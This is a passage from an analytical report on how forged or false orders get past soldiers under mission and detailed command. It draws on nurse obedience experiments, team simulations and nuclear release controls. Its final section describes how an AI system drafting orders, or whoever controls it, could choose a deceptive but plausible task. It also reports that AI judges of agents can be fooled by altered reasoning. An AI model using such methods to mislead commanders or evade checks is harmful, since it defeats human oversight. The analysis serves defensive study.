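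The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues came much closer to testing suspicion. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on its label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient.

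Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug. Hospital rules did not allow them to take such orders by telephone, and Astroten was not on the ward's list of approved drugs. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

In this report's terms, this was a forged order. It failed every check that the recipient of a detailed order can make, including checks of the sender, the procedure and the written dose limit. The nurses could have made these checks in under a minute without special knowledge.

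In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said that they had not noticed the dose was too high. The others had noticed, but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. A subordinate is therefore more likely to stop a false order if he notices the discrepancy and trusts his own reading of it more than the sender's authority. Training soldiers only to spot errors will help them notice discrepancies, but may not make them more willing to trust their own reading.

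The interviews also suggest why an order given by telephone did not make the nurses suspicious. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone, against the rules, and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. When genuine orders often break a rule, a false order that breaks it does not stand out. Similarly, if a battalion often sends out changes without an authentication code, its captains will get used to accepting orders without one, including false orders.

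The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because they were mostly students, worked or studied at another hospital, and had no impatient doctor on the phone. Simply Psychology also describes a 2025 study in which 414 adults predicted how people would behave in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, where 65% of volunteers gave what they took to be dangerous shocks. The adults expected much less obedience, and less from themselves than from others. Telling half of them the true figure did not significantly change their predictions about themselves. Soldiers who feel sure they would recognize a false order are probably no better at judging themselves.

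### What the other nurses knew

Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson repeated the test under different conditions. According to Simply Psychology, the caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug they also knew. The nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 were prepared to give the overdose.

Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with samples this small. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses and about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. But three things changed at once between the studies, and the results don't show which of them mattered.

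Competence probably played a part. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study knew what too much Valium does to a patient, so they could judge the order by its effect. Hofling's nurses had only the label, because the researchers had invented Astroten. Rank and Jacobson thought that knowledge of the drug, together with normal contact between colleagues, explained the refusals. The same distinction applies at Marl. A captain who has studied the river bank can reject a report that tanks have climbed it, but he knows nothing about saboteurs in civilian cars and has to take a report of them on trust. Training in tactics protects him against false orders that get the tactics wrong, but a careful deceiver will lie about something else.

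JoVE, which publishes teaching material on experiments, credits the fall in compliance to the chance to discuss decisions with others. The design doesn't fully support that claim, but nurses do consult colleagues in this way. *The current status of nurses–doctors collaboration in clinical decision and its outcome* reports interviews in Tanzania in which nurses described asking one another whether a doctor was right after he had dismissed their advice. One had recommended two drugs for a patient with asthma, and the doctor ordered something else. Her colleagues agreed with her, they gave the drugs she had recommended, and the patient recovered. This resembles disciplined disobedience, except that she consulted others first. The risk is that colleagues can agree with one another and still be wrong.

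Colleagues can also spread a mistake. *Experiences of pressure to conform in postgraduate medical education* describes an experiment in which most medical and nursing students reported wrong vital signs after hearing people working for the researchers give the same wrong readings. If the neighbouring company has received the same false order and is already carrying it out, calling it may remove the captain's last doubts.

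Consultation also takes time. The nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* usually checked doctors' orders in pairs, largely because they feared legal trouble if something went wrong. On busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed their usual routine. A deceiver can exploit this by sending a routine-looking order at a busy moment. People under pressure do sometimes speak up, though. In a 2022 simulation that Simply Psychology describes, 59 students training as respiratory therapists and paramedics watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube. Thirty-eight challenged him directly, and those with more to think about did so more often. But they could see the failure themselves, and people who receive a false order seldom have such direct evidence that something is wrong.

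Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time a doctor gave them an order they thought could harm a patient. JoVE reports that the nurses who refused felt more personally responsible than those who complied. This agrees with the results for the cadets, but the nurses were describing their own past conduct, and those who complied had a reason to remember the order as the doctor's responsibility.

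### Trust in a commander

Mission command requires commanders to trust subordinates they cannot watch, and subordinates to trust that the commander's purpose is worth pursuing. In an August 2025 article in the U.S. Army's special operations journal, Captain Benjamin Daniels argues that trust should be the default rather than a reward for flawless performance. He writes that subordinates must trust that their superiors have done the necessary analysis and issued clear orders "with the correct intent".

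Daniels mainly wants to stop senior officers from interfering in tactical decisions. But a captain who follows his advice on trusting superiors will assume that they have a reason for their orders, which is what a deceiver needs him to assume. About ten of Hofling's nurses made the same assumption about the dose a doctor ordered.

Trust can also lead a listener to believe a false report despite doubts. Captain Takashima believed an unlikely report from a pilot. If someone had misled the pilot, Takashima's confidence in him would have helped to turn a battalion the wrong way.

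A captain who trusts his colonel believes that the colonel is honest and competent. That trust gives him no reason to think that a particular message came from the colonel, or that the colonel's own information is sound. People easily extend their trust in a commander to everything that arrives in his name, which can lead them to accept forged orders and genuine orders based on false information. A captain could trust his colonel completely and still telephone him to ask whether he had sent the order.

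Trust may also help to expose a false order, because people who know a commander well can notice when an order is out of character. The Marine Corps' implicit communication relies on long acquaintance, and a staff that has served with a colonel for two years knows the phrases he uses and what he would never ask for. The impostors in Operation Corona would have found it harder to fool a pilot who recognised his own controller's voice.

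There is little direct evidence for this check. In Rank and Jacobson's experiment, the caller used the name of a doctor whom the nurses knew, and nearly all of them refused the order. They may have thought that this doctor would never order such a dose. Or the name may have made the order more believable, but their knowledge of Valium still led them to refuse. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a familiar name is not enough to get a dangerous order carried out.

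Familiarity is least useful for detecting false orders when the commander himself is lying, as Hase was to Remer. A commander who knows his subordinates well can choose a story they are likely to believe.

A more reliable benefit of trust may be that it makes questions cheaper. Suppose a captain thinks there is a chance *P* that an order is false. Let *H* be the harm that a question would prevent if it is, and *C* what the question costs him in delay and in his commander's opinion of him. Asking is worthwhile if

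*P* × *H* > *C*

In an invented example, *H* is 1,000. A captain who distrusts his commander puts *P* at 2%, but expects an angry reply, so *C* is 30. The expected benefit of asking is 20, so he keeps quiet. A captain who trusts his commander puts *P* at 1%, but knows the commander will not mind, so *C* is 5. The expected benefit is 10, so he asks. If his trust grows until he puts *P* at 0.4%, the benefit falls to 4 and he stops asking.

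In this model, questions become more likely with some trust but less likely with too much. Hofling's interviews are evidence that *C* matters, since the nurses expected that refusing would make their working lives very difficult. The case of Lieutenant Hagen is also evidence, since his suspicion might have gone no further if his commander had treated doubt as disloyalty.

Mission command does not guarantee that subordinates can ask without risk whether an order is genuine. A colonel who gives his captains great freedom may still take "did you really send this?" as an insult. Under detailed command, a strict headquarters may require captains to ask that question every time and punish anyone who doesn't, so a captain asks because of the rule, whatever he thinks of the colonel.

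### How far the results apply to soldiers

Hofling's nurses are a better comparison for the captain at Marl than the cadets in the scanner. They were professionals at work, they did not know they were being tested, and a stranger with apparent authority gave them a hurried order. Soldiers probably fail to suspect false orders for the same reasons the nurses did: they overlook details, assume that a superior knows something they don't, and accept irregularities that they see every day.

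Hofling's percentages do not apply to military units today. Hofling tested 22 nurses in one country in the 1960s, when doctors had more power over nurses, and many hospitals have since introduced electronic orders and rules for reading instructions back. The nurses also had a label stating the maximum dose, while a captain has no label telling him how long he may close a bridge, so he would have less to alert him to a problem than the nurses who overlooked the dose limit.

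Soldiers risk more than nurses do by refusing an order, but they usually risk little by asking about it. The nurses' failure to ask about Dr Smith is therefore more relevant here than their failure to refuse him. In combat, a captain may have nobody to ask. Like Hofling's nurses, he is then alone when the order arrives, and he has only his own knowledge of the ground and the purpose to judge it by.

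An army could adapt Hofling's method to test its own units. During an exercise, a stranger would telephone company commanders with an order that broke a known rule or defeated the purpose of the exercise, and observers would stop anyone who began to carry it out. Half of the commanders would know the purpose beforehand, and the rest would know only their tasks. The observers would have to record whether each commander noticed anything wrong, whom he called and what he assumed, because in Hofling's experiment the nurses who noticed the wrong dose acted the same way as those who missed it.

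## How far a false order spreads and what limits it

A false order can fail even if the captain who receives it suspects nothing. His battalion commander may see the company heading for the wrong place, or another captain may mention that his orders are different. Even if nobody notices, the deceiver gains little if the action he wants requires a code or a second headquarters' approval.

### What the true commander can see

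If a forged order sends a captain from the quarry to the Marl bridge under detailed command, his next half-hourly report reveals the mistake, about 15 minutes later on average. Under mission command, his commander has less reason to question the move, because the captain might have made it for a good reason of his own and plan to explain it that evening.

Suppose, using invented figures, that forged orders put 0.1% of companies in the wrong place on any given day. Under detailed command, another 1% are out of place because of breakdowns and bad map-reading. Under mission command, another 20% are out of place, mostly because their captains saw something the plan had missed. If a commander finds a company out of place, the chance that a forger sent it there is about 9% under detailed command and 0.5% under mission command.

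A commander who uses mission command can recover much of this by asking for reasons. The commander may take "I've moved to the bridge" for initiative, but "I've moved to the bridge as you ordered" immediately exposes the forgery. An army could require captains to name the order they are acting on whenever they report a move, which would add a few words to each report.

Close supervision does not help against a tainted order, because the company is where the commander sent it and checking on it only reassures him. A staff officer who keeps the map can also hide a forged order by leaving the company's marker at the quarry after the company has moved. This is easier if only headquarters compares units' positions.

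### How many people the deceiver has to fool

A forged radio message may mislead a single company. A false order that enters at brigade headquarters might pass down to three battalions of four companies each, and 12 captains would then receive it from superiors who believe it. The deceiver can gain more, but he also has to fool more people. If one battalion commander recognizes the order as false, his four companies are not misled, even if their captains would have believed it.

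Suppose that a false order reaches *n* captains, and let *p* now be one captain's chance of noticing, not the whole force's. If they notice independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 20, the probability that at least one captain is not fooled is 0.64. A deceiver with a 95% chance of fooling each captain will therefore probably fail to fool all 20.

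But captains who have heard the same story from the same colonel do not judge it independently, because its quality may lead them all to believe it or several to suspect it at once. In every row of the table, a captain has an average 5% chance of noticing that the order is false. The rows differ only in how strongly the captains' judgments are correlated.

| How the 20 captains judge | Chance that at least one notices |
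|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 5% chance | 0.64 |
| Half of the stories fool everyone, and each captain has a 10% chance of seeing through the rest | 0.44 |
| Four in five stories fool everyone, and each captain has a 25% chance of seeing through the rest | 0.20 |
| Either all of them notice or none does | 0.05 |

Both styles of command make captains judge alike in some ways. Under detailed command, all 20 captains apply the same checks of form, so a forgery made with a stolen codebook gets past them all. Under mission command, they share one statement of intent and much of their training, so a lie in the intent misleads them all. But mission command also asks each captain to compare the order with what he sees on his own stretch of ground. If the false story depends on tanks crossing the river, one captain may be at the only ford and able to see that none have crossed.

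The formula also counts a captain who notices and tells nobody. On average, one of the 20 notices, and if he cannot warn the others, the other 19 companies still carry out the order. If *w* is the chance that his warning gets out and people believe it, the chance of a useful warning is

1 − (1 − *pw*)ⁿ

If only a quarter of warnings succeed, it falls from 0.64 to 0.22. Under detailed command, he would normally warn headquarters, which can stop all 20 companies with one message if the deceiver does not work there. Under mission command, he can also warn his neighbours, who may warn theirs. This takes longer, and each captain along the way has to believe the warning, but a deceiver in headquarters cannot block it alone.

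Captains who talk to each other can also discover that the deceiver has told them contradictory stories. In a line of twenty companies, 19 pairs of captains can compare orders if they talk only to their neighbours, and 190 pairs can if everyone can talk to everyone. The deceiver can avoid contradictions by telling them all the same story, but then one captain who disproves it can warn all the others.

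### Hierarchies and leaderless teams in the ELICIT game

Captains who each know one piece of an operation might discover its purpose by combining what they know. Researchers have studied a similar task with ELICIT (Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing and Trust), a computer game in which 17 players act as intelligence analysts. The players try to work out who is planning a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The game distributes 68 short clues among them, and no player can solve the plot alone.

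In the hierarchical version, a leader has four teams, each responsible for one of the four questions and able to use only its own noticeboard. The "edge" version has no leaders or teams, and everyone can use all four noticeboards. It resembles mission command in that people talk freely to their neighbours and choose what to work on, but it is not a model of mission command, which keeps commanders and their authority.

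Leweling and Nissen (2007), in *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations*, ran 16 sessions with 68 people, mostly postgraduate students with military or government experience. Members of edge teams gave their answers after about 34 minutes on average, and members of hierarchies after about 44. Edge teams scored 0.69 for accuracy and hierarchies 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was not statistically significant.

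In two of the four groups, players could also send each other postcards with their current theory of the plot. These groups scored 0.72 for accuracy, against 0.61 for the groups that could exchange only clues. In the hierarchies, postcards went only to a player's direct superior or subordinates, and answers came about 14 minutes later than in hierarchies without postcards. The edge teams lost almost no time. This suggests that captains should tell each other what they think an operation is for, as well as what their orders are. But some of the difference may come from who was playing, since the groups with postcards were students on command and control courses, while the others were mostly information science doctoral students or people with a special operations or intelligence background.

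Other trials favoured edge teams more clearly. *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) summarises 26 trials, 13 with each kind of team, in which edge teams were faster, shared more information and were more often correct. However, in *Phase Space Shifts in Command Structures in Networked Systems*, Stanton, Walker and Sorensen examined who communicated with whom in ELICIT data from seven research sites. Both kinds of team had settled into a similar star-shaped pattern, with most information flowing to the centre. The researchers think the game itself causes this, because it has one fixed solution that somebody has to assemble. ELICIT may therefore understate how differently hierarchical and decentralised units behave on a task that keeps changing.

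#### Software players

Manso also replaced the people with software agents and ran the game 135 times. He compared five arrangements, each with 27 combinations of slow, average and fast agents. The table gives the average results.

| Arrangement | Clues that reached the person at the top | Clues that reached each team leader | Effectiveness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated teams | 4 | 16 | 0.18 |
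| Team leaders linked through a go-between | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Hierarchy with a coordinator who sees all noticeboards | 68 | 20 | 0.97 |
| Teams with leaders and open communication | 68 | 68 | 0.99 |
| Edge, where every member received all 68 clues | no leader | no team leaders | 0.95 |

The hierarchy with a coordinator did about as well as the open arrangements, and each member received about a tenth as many messages. But Manso counted the hierarchy as successful even if only the coordinator found the answer, and software agents pass on clues more reliably than people do. In earlier runs with human players, the same arrangement ranked fourth out of five for effectiveness.

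The coordinator resembles a battalion commander under detailed command. He is well placed to discover a forged order, since every report reaches him. If he is the deceiver, or believes the deceiver, the rest of the force depends on team leaders who have seen 20 of the 68 clues. Open communication takes much more effort, but it lets every team leader check the coordinator's conclusion. Mission command most resembles teams with leaders and open communication, though no captain in the field hears everything his neighbours know.

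#### Clues that arrive in the wrong place

Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, ran experiments with software agents, varying where the clues arrived. An ordinary hierarchy solved the plot only when each clue went straight to the team responsible for the question it concerned. Otherwise it failed, even under different rules for sharing information. When more than half of the clues started in the wrong place, even a hierarchy with many links between teams failed. Members of the hierarchy ignored about 20% of the clues they received, while members of edge teams used them all.

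Evidence that an order is false will often reach someone other than the person who needs it. The rifleman at the Marl roadblock hears from a driver that she is a member of parliament, but his job is to check cars, and nobody has asked him for political news. Alberts and Vassiliou describe a real failure of this kind after the bombing in Oslo on 22 July 2011. A citizen gave police a description of the likely bomber and his vehicle registration number. The information took two hours to reach the people who needed it, and by then the man had begun shooting people on the island of Utøya.

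In all these experiments the clues were true, although many were irrelevant, and the players knew there was a plot to find. Nobody gave them an order to carry out. A captain with one false order has no reason to start looking for a plot, so the results are better evidence of how well units could investigate a suspicion than of how likely they are to have one.

### When people keep quiet or headquarters is wrong

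A rifleman may also keep a suspicion to himself because he doubts his sergeant wants to hear it. In *A Trust-Based Framework for Information Sharing Behavior in Command and Control Environments*, Chan, Cho and Adalı (2013) simulated a group of 20, about the size of a platoon, with 200 facts spread among its members, half of them useful. They varied how willing members were to pass facts on and measured how much the commander learned or, where there was no commander, how much the best-informed member learned.

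When willingness was low or moderate, a strict hierarchy did worst. The commander learned more if two members of each team could also talk to other teams, because a fact that one man failed to report could reach the commander by another route. An edge group also did better than the strict hierarchy, but it needed more messages and took longer to reach its best level. An army that expects soldiers to keep quiet might therefore get most of the benefit from a few links between companies, while keeping its commanders.

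This model does not include lies. Members of the edge group send information first to those they trust, and they trust those who have sent them useful facts. A deceiver could exploit this by sending accurate information for a while before sending something false.

A Carnegie Mellon University simulation did include false information. *Impact of Information Loss and Information Error on Network-enabled Decision-making* (Martin, Morgan and colleagues, 2010) modelled organisations of 500 or 2,000 people, each of whom had to make 13 decisions. They could learn from each other or from central sources (radio, a website and email). The researchers varied how often the central sources were unavailable, how many people could not reach them, and how much of the sources' information was wrong, setting each at 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

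Contact with the central sources improved decisions when all the information they sent was accurate, and worsened them when it was all wrong. When 33% or 67% of the information was wrong, being cut off made no reliable difference. If a deceiver controls an entire headquarters, units that manage without it may do better than units that keep listening. This favours mission command, which prepares units to work without headquarters. But if a deceiver falsifies only one order in 1,000, the information is still almost entirely accurate, and a captain who ignored headquarters to avoid the false order would lose far more than he gained.

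The researchers also noticed a pattern they had not set out to test. Decisions were least accurate in organisations made up of tight groups with few links between them, because members of a group came to know and decide the same things, right or wrong. Companies and platoons are tight groups. If the same happens among real soldiers, a company that has believed a false order will be hard to correct from inside, and someone outside it will have to question the order. However, the simulated people never question a source, so the model covers how errors spread but not whether anyone catches them.

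### Acting unless told to stop

The U.S. Navy uses a style between mission command and detailed command, which it calls command by negation. A ship's captain tells his superior what he is about to do "unless otherwise directed", and the superior answers only if he objects, so the captain keeps his initiative but his superior can still stop him. The Navy extended the idea from single ships to whole groups of ships in the 1980s, when commanders at sea were receiving more information than they could handle.

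If a forger orders the company at Marl to close the road, the captain under command by negation tells battalion headquarters, "Closing the road at 0800 as ordered, unless otherwise directed." The commander learns of the forgery before anyone has turned back a car. These notices can also expose an operation that a deceiver has divided into routine tasks, because those about the bridge, the convoy and the level crossing all reach one headquarters on the same morning.

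The weakness is that silence counts as consent. If the radio fails, the deceiver jams it, or nobody reads the captain's message in time, he hears no objection and closes the road. Twenty companies that each send 15 notices a day produce 300, which take five hours to read at a minute each. A tired staff officer will skim most of them. If captains had to wait for approval, a jammed radio would stop the false order but also genuine ones, so an enemy could paralyse the force just by jamming its radios.

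### Who can release a nuclear weapon

Armed forces rarely accept silence as consent for acts that nobody can undo. Nuclear forces are the extreme case, and they face what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Their weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never be used by accident or without authority. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that nuclear states have balanced these aims differently from one another and over time.

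Under assertive control, top leaders keep the ability to release nuclear weapons, for example by holding the codes that unlock them, while under delegative control lower-level commanders have that ability. Narang, in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications), separates the ability to use a weapon from the authority to do so. A submarine crew might be able to launch a missile without having the authority to decide to launch it.

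A deceiver needs people who are able to act, whether or not they have the authority. Under delegative control, he only has to convince the crew, perhaps by telling them that an enemy has destroyed the capital. Under assertive control, a crew that believes him still cannot fire without the codes. So assertive control can hold down *G*, the deceiver's gain, even when he is likely to fool the crew. It fails if he obtains the codes or works through someone who has them. In the disputed Okinawa story of 1962, the mistaken launch order carried codes that matched the crew's.

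Assertive control also makes the person at the top a more valuable target. The James Martin Center observes that a two-person rule, under which neither of two people can act alone, is common throughout the chain of command, yet several countries concentrate the legal authority to order nuclear use. A deceiver who convinces a leader who holds that authority that missiles are on their way obtains a genuine order, which will pass every check by the officers below. Two officers are also a weaker safeguard if they rely on the same message. If each would believe a forgery half the time, both would believe it a quarter of the time if they judged independently, but close to half the time if they read the same screen and reason alike.

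Narang argues that the choice between assertive and delegative control is a question of timing, because every state eventually gives someone lower in the chain of command the ability to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argues that doing so early makes crises less stable. The risk of false orders is another reason to delay. In a crisis, soldiers expect shocking orders, so a forged one looks less odd than in peacetime, and early delegation means more people could carry it out.

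### Explaining widely while holding back authority

An army does not have to choose between telling soldiers the purpose and controlling what they do. Telling them the purpose gives them a better chance of noticing a false order, and holding back authority for a few acts limits the harm if they do not notice. Narang makes a similar point about nuclear states, which may use different forms of control for different parts of their forces. At Marl, a battalion commander might write:

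> The field hospital in Marl is moving west tomorrow and needs the main road until noon. Your company will hold the bridge so that the hospital gets away. Place your platoons as you like and tell me afterwards. If you want to close the road, tell me first and give me ten minutes to object. Do not detain civilians or blow up the bridge until brigade and I have both confirmed it.

This order gives the captain three levels of freedom, depending on the act.

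| Act | Rule | If the captain cannot reach headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Move platoons, dig in, send out patrols | Act and report afterwards | He acts |
| Close the road | Announce it and wait ten minutes | He acts after ten minutes |
| Detain civilians, blow up the bridge | Wait for battalion and brigade to confirm | He does not act |

Suppose a forger then tells him that saboteurs are coming and that he must close the road and arrest everyone in the cars. The order looks odd to the captain because he knows about the hospital. If he believes it anyway, his notice about the road gives the battalion commander ten minutes to disown it. If the forger has jammed the radio, the captain closes the road but arrests nobody. If the battalion commander himself is lying, the captain still needs the brigade, which helps only if the brigade's information about events did not come from the battalion.

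This safeguard can also block genuine orders. If enemy tanks reach the river while the radio is dead, the captain cannot blow up the bridge. The German army had this kind of problem in the last months of the Second World War. After an accidental explosion destroyed a bridge at Cologne in October 1944, Hitler required a written order before anyone blew up a bridge. When American troops reached the Rhine bridge at Remagen in March 1945, its defenders lost time over the written order. The charges then failed to bring the bridge down, so the rule was probably not the main reason the Americans captured it.

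Commanders can reduce this disadvantage by giving authority in advance for a stated situation, as President Eisenhower did in the 1950s for some uses of nuclear weapons. The battalion commander could add, "If you see enemy tanks on the east bank, blow up the bridge without asking." The wording of the condition matters a great deal because a deceiver can try to fake it, which would be hard if the captain has to see the tanks for himself but easy if a radio report is enough.

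It is harder to decide which acts to hold back. Arrests and demolitions are obvious choices, but a deceiver can pick an act that looks easy to undo and time it so that it does lasting damage. Closing a road for a morning is usually harmless, but it could change the outcome of a vote held at noon. An army could also require confirmation for any order that concerns parliament, broadcasting stations or elected officials, however mild the act. This rule would have covered much of what the conspirators asked of the guard battalion in Berlin in July 1944. It would not cover the Marl bridge unless somebody had told the captain who would be crossing it.

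## What changes when AI writes and checks the orders

At Marl, the battalion commander can stop a false roadblock only if the captain's notice reaches him. If an AI system reads the notices, drafts the orders and answers the companies' questions, whoever controls the system controls much of what the commander and his captains learn about each other. The system could also catch mistakes that a tired staff would miss. The effect on false orders depends on how much of this work armed forces hand over to AI.

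### What armed forces use so far

Most of the military AI that public sources describe sorts information for people to act on. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) surveys the main systems. The U.S. Army's Maven Smart System finds objects in satellite images and recommends targets. According to public reports, it cut the time needed to process imagery for a strike recommendation from 12 hours to less than a minute. The Army Intelligence Data Platform organises battlefield data for intelligence staffs, and Ukraine's DELTA system picks out enemy equipment in drone video. Freestone reports in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* that soldiers in Ukraine have also typed questions into a mobile app from the American company Palantir and received answers selected by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

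The U.S. Army has experimented with Next Generation Command and Control, which puts data from its separate systems in one place. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing test methods can support the promises of rigorous testing made for such systems. They reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and concluded that AI agents weaken the assumptions behind those practices. They worked from documents and a dozen interviews, ran no tests of their own, and illustrated the problems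 with invented scenarios.

None of these descriptions includes an AI system that drafts orders for a commander to sign, although classified programmes may go further. Matei and Reed propose agents that rank possible plans and send junior leaders short guidance. Even a system that doesn't write orders can taint them, for example by supplying the three options a commander chooses from.

Freestone advises the Australian Army to use language models for low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, but not for tasks that need a high level of trust. An error in low-stakes work can still lead to a false order. If a summary reports tanks that nobody saw, a commander may send a company to stop them.

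### A false task that fits a true purpose

An AI system with the battalion's, brigade's and division's orders on file could draft an intent that agrees with all of them. A captain who compared his task with the purposes one and two levels up would find nothing wrong. Commanders can protect themselves to some extent by writing the intent themselves, as Field Marshal Slim did, but the system could still fit a false task to a genuine intent. Suppose the hospital at Marl is real, the commander has written that it needs the road until noon, and the system adds:

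> The ambulances will need a clear road. From 0800, turn back all civilian cars at the bridge until the hospital has passed.

The task serves the commander's purpose and also keeps members of parliament from their vote. The captain has no reason to doubt it, and the colonel may think it sensible when he hears it in the back-brief. The deception lies in choosing this task over others that would have helped the hospital just as well, such as giving the ambulances one lane. Every fact in the order is correct. A disloyal staff officer could do the same, but he would need to spot a task that serves both purposes, while a program could search through hundreds of candidates.

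AI drafting would also change how likely an odd-looking order is to be false. In the earlier example of 100,000 orders, 2% of the genuine ones looked odd to a captain who knew the purpose. Suppose that a system which checks every draft against the current plan cuts this to 0.5%. Suppose also that half of the 100 false orders come from outsiders and still look odd half the time, while the other half come through the system and look odd no more often than genuine ones. Captains would then see about 525 odd-looking orders, of which about 25 would be false.

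With AI drafting, the chance that an odd-looking order is false doubles, from 2.4% to 4.8%, and captains ask about a quarter as many questions. But they find only 25 false orders instead of 50, and almost none of those that came through the system. AI drafting therefore makes a force less vulnerable to outsiders but more vulnerable to anyone who can influence the AI.

Outsiders can use language models too, so a foreign forger no longer needs to write well in the captain's language or spend weeks studying the layout of a battalion order. He still needs the real grid references and timings, so checking an order's facts works better against him than checking its style.

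### More orders than anyone can read

Detailed orders take a long time to write, which limits how many a headquarters can issue. AI could remove that limit, but it would not make the commander read faster. If he has two hours a day for orders, he can spend 20 minutes on each of six, or two minutes on each of 60. His limited reading time affects detailed command more, because a mission order takes less time to read and leaves the details to the captain.

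In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system keeps proposing new tasks for units, and officers have the least time to review the proposals when the fighting is heaviest. Approval becomes routine, and the system in effect makes the decisions. Richard and colleagues want headquarters to record how often officers reject a recommendation and why. Matei and Reed, by contrast, suggest measuring trust by how often users adopt recommendations. An adoption rate of 99% could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that nobody reads them. A headquarters could find out which by planting a few bad recommendations every week and counting how many its officers catch.

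AI's ability to write detailed orders quickly would also help a deceiver who divides an operation into routine tasks. A program could write a plausible reason for each of ten companies in a few minutes, without forgetting what it had already written and contradicting itself. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate AI agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and a coordinating program combines their work. Staff officers no longer settle these matters with each other, so their cross-checking disappears. At Marl, such cross-checking might have led a supply officer to wonder why three companies had asked for road barriers on the same morning.

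### When the system answers the question

An AI assistant could make captains more willing to ask questions. Hofling's nurses feared an angry doctor, but a program does not get angry or write a captain's annual report, so he risks almost nothing by asking. It can quickly answer questions about a timing or an abbreviation without taking the commander's time.

An AI assistant is a poor source for a captain who wants to know whether an order is genuine. It may draw on the same data as the program that drafted the order, so he can't rely on it as an independent check. It can also give a better explanation than the order did. If he asks why civilian cars may not cross a bridge, the assistant will cite the bridge's width and the number of ambulances, and he may become more confident in the order.

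A captain who calls headquarters to check an order may still get a wrong answer, because the person who replies may be reading from the same AI system. Richard and colleagues imagine a naval system that maintains a picture of the situation across changes of watch, but passes on its own inferences mixed with sensor observations, so the new officer cannot tell them apart. On land, a heat source that might have been a tank at two in the morning could be listed as "enemy armour at the ford" by six, and the officer at headquarters would believe it when repeating it to the captain.

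| What an AI system could do | Check it weakens | What can still expose a false order |
|---|---|---|
| Fit an intent or a task to every higher purpose | Comparing the order with the purposes above it | The commander's own account of what he decided and why |
| Write accurate, consistent orders for many units | Looking for wrong facts and contradictions | What soldiers see on the ground, and a rehearsal where captains meet |
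| Answer questions at once | Asking headquarters for clarification | The patrol that made the original report |
| Summarise reports and update the map | The commander's supervision of his units | Radio logs that the companies keep, and sightings by neighbours |

The checks in the last column work because somebody remembers, sees or wrote down something that did not pass through the system. Mission command gives captains more practice talking to their neighbours, but this protects them less if their messages travel through the same software, which may summarise or delay them. Detailed command leaves more records, such as signed orders and logs of authentication codes, but these help only if people keep them outside the system and read them.

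An army could also use a second AI system to check orders. It could compare every order with the plan, the codes and the purposes of all higher headquarters, and it would not skip half of the facts as a tired captain might. This should work well against clumsy forgeries and honest mistakes, but judging whether an order's purpose is genuine is harder. Richard and colleagues review studies of AI models that judge the work of AI agents. In one, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. In another, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the judging criteria without changing their meaning. If order-checking systems share this weakness, a deceiver could get a bad order past one by giving a more convincing explanation for it. The second system would also need its own data, because it could not catch an invented report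 of tanks if it relied on the same report.

### Which style AI favours

In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) expect AI to support mission command. They imagine an infantry company in 2028 whose commander uses drone and satellite data to choose the ground he needs. Algorithms suggest where to fight, and the platoon leaders refine the suggestions and issue quick orders. Jensen and Kwon think leaders will need better education to understand how the systems reach their recommendations.

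Matei and Reed think mission command depends on masses of detail going up and short guidance coming down. They suggest AI might help by condensing the detail and sending each leader only what he needs. In their example, a battalion commander gets one message instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges. The message tells him that the main supply route is out of action and recommends another.

Others expect AI to weaken mission command. The U.S. Army lists the effect of AI on disciplined initiative among its open research questions, and summarises several Air Force papers on it. Captain Stephanie Albanese (2025) argues that if AI gives every level of command the same picture at the same time, senior commanders will see less need for mission command. Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) describes how a senior commander who watches a captain depart slightly from what he expected feels compelled to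 intervene, and how the captain then gets used to waiting for instructions. Matei and Reed accept that senior leaders will be tempted to intervene.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, argues that AI encourages both central control and delegation, and that commanders should move between the two as the situation changes. It also reports that the French Army has observed some centralising digital tools slowing down or discouraging subordinates' initiative. This is the closest thing to field evidence in a debate that otherwise consists of predictions. Hewson could already micromanage a platoon with green symbols on a screen, so more central control seems the safer prediction where commanders have reliable communications. Where the enemy jams those communications, a general cannot interfere, however good his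 software is.

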